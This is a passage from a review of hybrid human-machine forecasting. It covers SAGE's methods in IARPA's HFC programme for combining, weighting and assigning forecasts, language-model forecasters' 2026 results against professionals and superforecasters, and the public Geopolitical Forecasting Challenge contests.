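The only difference is in the last term, because the model replaces one voter. With p = 0.7 and m = 0.8, the rule is right 82.6% of the time and the majority vote 78.4%. The rule is right more often than the majority vote whenever the model is more accurate than a person.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to 52 questions with two possible answers, using 1,055 forecasts by 111 people from the charts group. The rule beat the three-person majority by 10.4 percentage points and needed 28% fewer human judgments, but PHE2 alone did even better. People agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the model, so when the first person was wrong and PHE2 was right, the second person often made the same mistake as the first.

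Several choices in the study help explain why the model looks stronger than it did in 2023:

- Berger and colleagues counted only whether a forecast was on the right side of a cutoff. A wrong forecast of 99% counts the same as a wrong forecast of 51%, which hides the extreme errors that hurt the models' Brier scores.
- They compared PHE2 with majority votes in which everyone counts equally. The 2023 benchmark was the best of SAGE's methods for combining probabilities, which could draw on people's past accuracy and favor recent forecasts.
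- They used only forecasts made at least seven days before a question was settled, while the 2023 scores covered every day. People may gain most from the news in the final week.
- They chose the model's cutoff to make the rule as accurate as possible, but fixed the cutoff for people at 50%. The results held when they chose the cutoff on some questions and tested it on others, so this was not simply overfitting, but people never got the same adjustment.

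The 52 questions are also a smaller and narrower set than the 153 in the earlier comparison. PHE2 can have picked the right side more often than small groups of equally weighted voters even if a well-designed aggregate gave slightly better probabilities.

### Forecasts by language models in 2026

Large language models can read the news and reason about an election or a resignation, so they can attempt the questions that SAGE's time-series models could not.

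*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search the news separately, and each estimates a probability. A supervising copy runs more searches to settle disagreements among them. A final statistical step moves the answer away from 50%, because language models' estimates tend to be too close to it. The system was slightly less accurate than prediction markets, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone, for the same reason that combining helped in HFC.

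The best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The newest results come from a summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four individual places. Choosing good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

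ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, divides its questions much as HFC did. Its "dataset" questions come from series such as ACLED and FRED, and its "market" questions from prediction platforms, often about one-off events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), in May AI systems matched superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on dataset questions. A system from the company Cassi AI has since ranked above them on market questions, though the institute considers the overall results closer to a tie than a win.

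The evidence from ForecastBench is weaker than that from Metaculus because its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. A separate problem is that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters had clearly beaten that price by 11 August, so a system could do well by copying it.

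These results leave little support for the older view, repeated in the review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, that AI underperforms where data are sparse. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that the open problem is now how far this success extends to unusual questions. An example is a conditional forecast of how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

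## How weighting, selecting and assigning forecasters changed accuracy

When dozens of people forecast the same question, SAGE decided how much each forecast should count. It also influenced who answered which question. Its method of combining forecasts accounts for about a third of its lead in season 2.

### SAGE's best method for combining forecasts

Benjamin and colleagues describe the method behind SAGE's best slot. For each question, it worked in this order:

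1. Keep only the most recent 40% of forecasts, and give the older ones among them less weight.
2. Give more weight to people with accurate records, people who revise often in small steps, and people who write longer explanations with more sources and figures.
3. Make individual forecasts less extreme, average them, and adjust how extreme the average is.
4. Add the model's forecast, counting it as several average forecasters.

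Much of this predates HFC. IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge* was a public prize contest that ran alongside season 1. Its baseline, built on the best methods from ACE, also favored recent forecasts, accurate people and frequent updaters, and extremized the average. It gave extra weight to people who had completed a short training course, but used no models.

Extremizing is useful because averages tend to be too cautious. Suppose four people each have a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each gives it 70%. Their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so the best forecast is above 70%, but their average is still 70%. A common correction raises the odds to a power k:

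new odds = (old odds)^k

A forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. With k = 2, the odds become 5.44, or 84%. With k = 0.5, they become 1.53, or 60%, so a k below 1 makes the forecast less extreme.

Extremizing makes forecasts less accurate when the average was not too cautious. If events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.42. Moving those forecasts to 84% worsens it to 0.46.

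SAGE's best slot made the average forecast less extreme at the start of season 2, then gradually shifted until it was making the average slightly more extreme by the end. Benjamin and colleagues say this restraint distinguished the method. It may have helped because the paid workers were overconfident, which would already have pushed their average toward 0% or 100%. SAGE researchers compared people's confidence with their results on a political quiz and classed 67% of season 2's forecasters as overconfident, against 39% of season 1's volunteers. However, the season 2 quiz had only 15 questions and did not measure knowledge reliably.

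In the final step, a time-series model counted as eight average forecasters. The less sophisticated models that SAGE used on other questions counted as four. Suppose people average 70% on a question with a time-series model, the model gives 40%, and every person has average weight. With four people, the result is

(4 × 70% + 8 × 40%) / 12 = 50%

With forty people, it is

(40 × 70% + 8 × 40%) / 48 = 65%

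SAGE originally set the model's weight relative to the whole crowd's. If the model counts a quarter as much as the crowd, the combined forecast is 64% whether four people answer or forty. Under the later rule, the model has two thirds of the weight when four people answer and one sixth when forty do. It also gets a larger share of the weight when the human forecasts are old or come from people with poor records. If the forty forecasts were old enough to count half as much, the combined forecast would fall from 65% to 61%.

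### Finding skilled forecasters

Weighting people by skill is difficult at the start of a season, when nobody has a record. Three SAGE researchers studied how soon past results become more useful than tests. In season 1, volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, numeracy, thinking style and political knowledge before forecasting. The researchers estimated the skill of the 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts, updating the estimates after every ten results, and compared them with accuracy on later questions.

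The tests helped at first, but in both seasons, after about 20 results, people's record of activity and accuracy in the competition predicted their later accuracy better. In season 1, until about 40 questions had closed, the number of forecasts a person had made was a better guide than their scores. In season 2, when paid workers all did similar amounts of work, past accuracy was the best guide as soon as any results were available.

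The researchers compared three measures of past accuracy. The simplest averaged a person's scores after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. The second also adjusted for timing, because forecasting gets easier as a question nears its closing date. The third, item response theory, comes from the design of exams and also gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones. The table shows how much of the variation in forecasters' later accuracy each measure explained when combined with activity, test scores and demographic data.

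| Measure of past accuracy | Season 1, after 80 results | Season 2, after 200 results |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 34% | 41% |
| Adjusted for timing | 41% | 48% |
| Item response theory | 57% | 53% |

Better measures of individual skill improved the combined forecast much less. On the last 64 questions of season 1, every skill-based weighting method beat equal weights, with a Cohen's d between 0.09 and 0.16. The two more elaborate measures beat the simple average by only 0.06 to 0.07. Weights that combined the best of these measures with test scores beat weights based on test scores alone by just 0.02. In season 2, the weighting methods that used past accuracy did not differ significantly from one another.

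The small differences make sense because the researchers weighted people by rank, and the three measures ranked them similarly. Most of the benefit came from having any reasonable estimate of skill. In Season 2, the researchers also cut the tests from 106 items to 36, and the shorter tests predicted accuracy almost as well.

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review more than 40 measures for identifying skilled forecasters. They rank past accuracy first, followed by agreement with other forecasters, behavior such as frequent updating, psychological tests, and expertise. Agreement with others is useful early in a season because it can be calculated before any question closes. They also report evidence that the skill of the people in a crowd may matter more than how their forecasts are combined.

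### Volunteers and paid workers

In Season 1, volunteers scored better than paid workers. Beger and Ward report average Brier scores of 0.32 for volunteers, 0.39 for the automatic model and 0.43 for paid workers. The comparison is rough because people chose which questions to answer, and because the scores are averaged over individual forecasts, so questions that attracted many forecasts count more.

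The two groups also worked under different conditions. The organizers put no paid workers in the charts-only group, where volunteers did best. Volunteers had been forecasting for eight weeks when the paid workers arrived, and those still active by then were probably the most interested. When people in the same experimental group are compared on the same type of question, the remaining gap is 0.11 to 0.19 among those who saw neither charts nor models, but only 0.06 to 0.07 among those with access to both. On a few questions that had a chart but no model forecast, volunteers with access to both did slightly worse than the paid workers, though these volunteers made only 73 forecasts.

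Whether someone was a volunteer or a paid worker explained less than 1% of the variation in scores. Beger and Ward think some paid workers may have consistently beaten the average volunteer, but they did not test this. A team that can track each person's record can therefore judge skill better from that record than from where the person was recruited.

### Matching people with questions

HFC's planners wanted systems that could handle more questions without more people. SAGE's main tool for this was software that ordered the open questions differently for each forecaster. It ranked a question higher if the person had done well on similarly worded questions, or if their past choices suggested they would answer it. It also moved neglected questions up and hid those that already had enough forecasts.

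During the season, Benjamin and colleagues compared the software's users, who received personal recommendations, with people who saw a standard list ordered by closing date and popularity. After about two months, the software's users began to score consistently better. By the end, their Brier scores were up to 7% lower, which was statistically significant. It is unclear how much of this came from matching people with subjects they understood. The software may also have steered them toward easier questions, which would have improved their scores anyway, and Benjamin and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted this comparison for difficulty.

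They also studied scale by simulation, removing forecasts from the season's records and recalculating the results. In one simulation, they deleted forecasters at random to imitate a crowd spread over too many questions. Accuracy fell as they deleted more people, but it fell less when the combined forecast included a model. The weighting rule should produce this result, because a model that counts as eight people gets a larger share of the weight as the crowd shrinks. The simulation covered only questions for which SAGE had its strongest model, so it doesn't show that models would protect accuracy on questions about resignations or other events without a data series.

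Another set of simulations removed forecasts more selectively, by dropping some of the worst-performing forecasters each time a batch of questions closed. A further version also limited the number of forecasts on popular questions.

| Forecasts used | Share of all forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.397 |
| Random selection | 62% | 0.402 |
| Without weak forecasters | 61.4% | 0.376 |
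| Without weak forecasters, and with a limit on popular questions | 37.8% | 0.375 |

Dropping weak forecasters produced almost all the improvement in accuracy. Limiting forecasts on popular questions barely changed accuracy but eliminated nearly a quarter of the original forecasts. Even deleting forecasts at random did little harm to accuracy, which suggests that many were redundant.

The gain might be smaller in SAGE's full system. SAGE's best slot already gave weak forecasters less weight and scored 0.3065, much better than the starting score of 0.397, so removing them would probably add less. The simulations also can't show how people would behave if the software turned them away from popular questions. Some might make careless forecasts on unfamiliar subjects, or leave.

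Benjamin and colleagues argue that the real advantage of a hybrid system is that it can handle more questions with the same number of people, though they call the size of this gain "an open hypothesis". The live test showed that recommendations improved accuracy, but it did not measure how many more questions a crowd of fixed size could cover.

### Why simple methods mostly won

SAGE also tried more complex ways to combine forecasts, but most did worse than the simple method. Some used several models at once, and others used machine learning to factor in the wording of questions, the language of people's explanations and the spread of their forecasts.

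Benjamin and colleagues blame a shortage of training data, which also held back SAGE's complex time-series models. The questions also came from sources with different formats and update schedules, so lessons from one source might not apply to another. The team had to retrain its complex methods mid-season to handle new sources.

The exception was anchor attention, a neural network that Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) adapted from machine translation in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*. Most weighting methods give a person the same weight on every subject, but anchor attention can give someone more weight on interest rates than on elections.

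The network turns the wording of the question into a list of numbers, a. It turns each forecast into another list, b, which reflects the probabilities, who made the forecast and when it arrived. Each forecast then gets the weight

weight = exp(a·b / √d) / sum of exp(a·b / √d) over all forecasts

Here a·b is large when the two lists match well, and d is their length. Training adjusts the lists so that forecasts likely to be accurate on that kind of question get more weight. Using the question as a fixed "anchor" keeps the weights from depending on who forecast last, as they would in standard attention, where the latest forecast would take the place of a.

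Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with ten invented forecasts of Hungary's interest rate. A simple average of the ten assigns a 38% probability to the correct answer. The network puts 92% of the weight on two of the forecasts, and its combined forecast assigns a 63% probability to the correct answer.

On 375 HFC questions, anchor attention had a Brier score of 0.2515. The best conventional method in the comparison, which used recency, past accuracy and extremizing, scored 0.3041. Standard attention scored 0.2865, so the anchor accounts for a large part of the gain.

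This 17% improvement is larger than SAGE's lead over the control group, but it comes from an analysis of past data, and the two versions of the paper describe the test differently. In the longer version, Huang and colleagues retrain the network each time a question closes, as a live system would. In the conference version, they attribute the same scores to cross-validation, dividing the questions into five groups and testing the network on each group after training it on the other four. That would let the network use a person's results from November to weight their forecasts from May. Benjamin and colleagues call anchor attention an exception to the poor results of complex methods, but their best live slot used the simple recipe.

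### The public forecasting contest

The Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge let outsiders try to improve on forecasts from the same kind of crowd. Entrants worked on largely the same questions as the HFC teams. IARPA gave them a continuously updated stream of anonymous individual forecasts and the combined baseline forecast. It supplied no other data, but entrants could use their own data and models. Each entrant could submit up to 25 methods. IARPA barred HFC participants to keep the funded teams' ideas out of the contest.

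The largest single prize was the $40,000 "Ultimate Forecaster" bonus. To win it, a team had to finish first overall and beat both the baseline and the best score from any HFC research team. IARPA announced that no team won it. DigitalDelphi, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, placed first. According to the laboratory, it finished ahead of 16 other teams on 165 questions.

An outside team probably outscored every funded HFC team in season 1, even though one bonus went unclaimed. The second-placed team, BEEFERS, won the "Star Forecaster" bonus. Under the published rules, that bonus was open to teams in second to fifth place that beat both the baseline and the top HFC score. IARPA's announcement does not include scores or describe the team's method.

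BEEFERS could pass this test without finishing first because the contest used one measure for the overall ranking and another for the comparison with HFC. The ranking added up a team's daily lead over the baseline, so questions that stayed open longer counted more. The comparison with HFC used the mean daily Brier score, which weighted every question equally.

IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, a second contest that ran alongside season 2, offered bonuses based on how far teams beat a baseline, with the top level starting at 20%. IARPA did not publish the percentages with the results, but the five winners shared a $120,000 bonus pool in the ratio 4:3:3:2:1, so the top team beat the baseline by at least 20% and the next two teams beat it by at least 15%. These figures can't be compared directly with SAGE's 10%, because the contest scored 304 questions instead of 398 and used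 its own baseline. Each entrant could submit up to 40 methods, so luck probably contributed to the winning scores.
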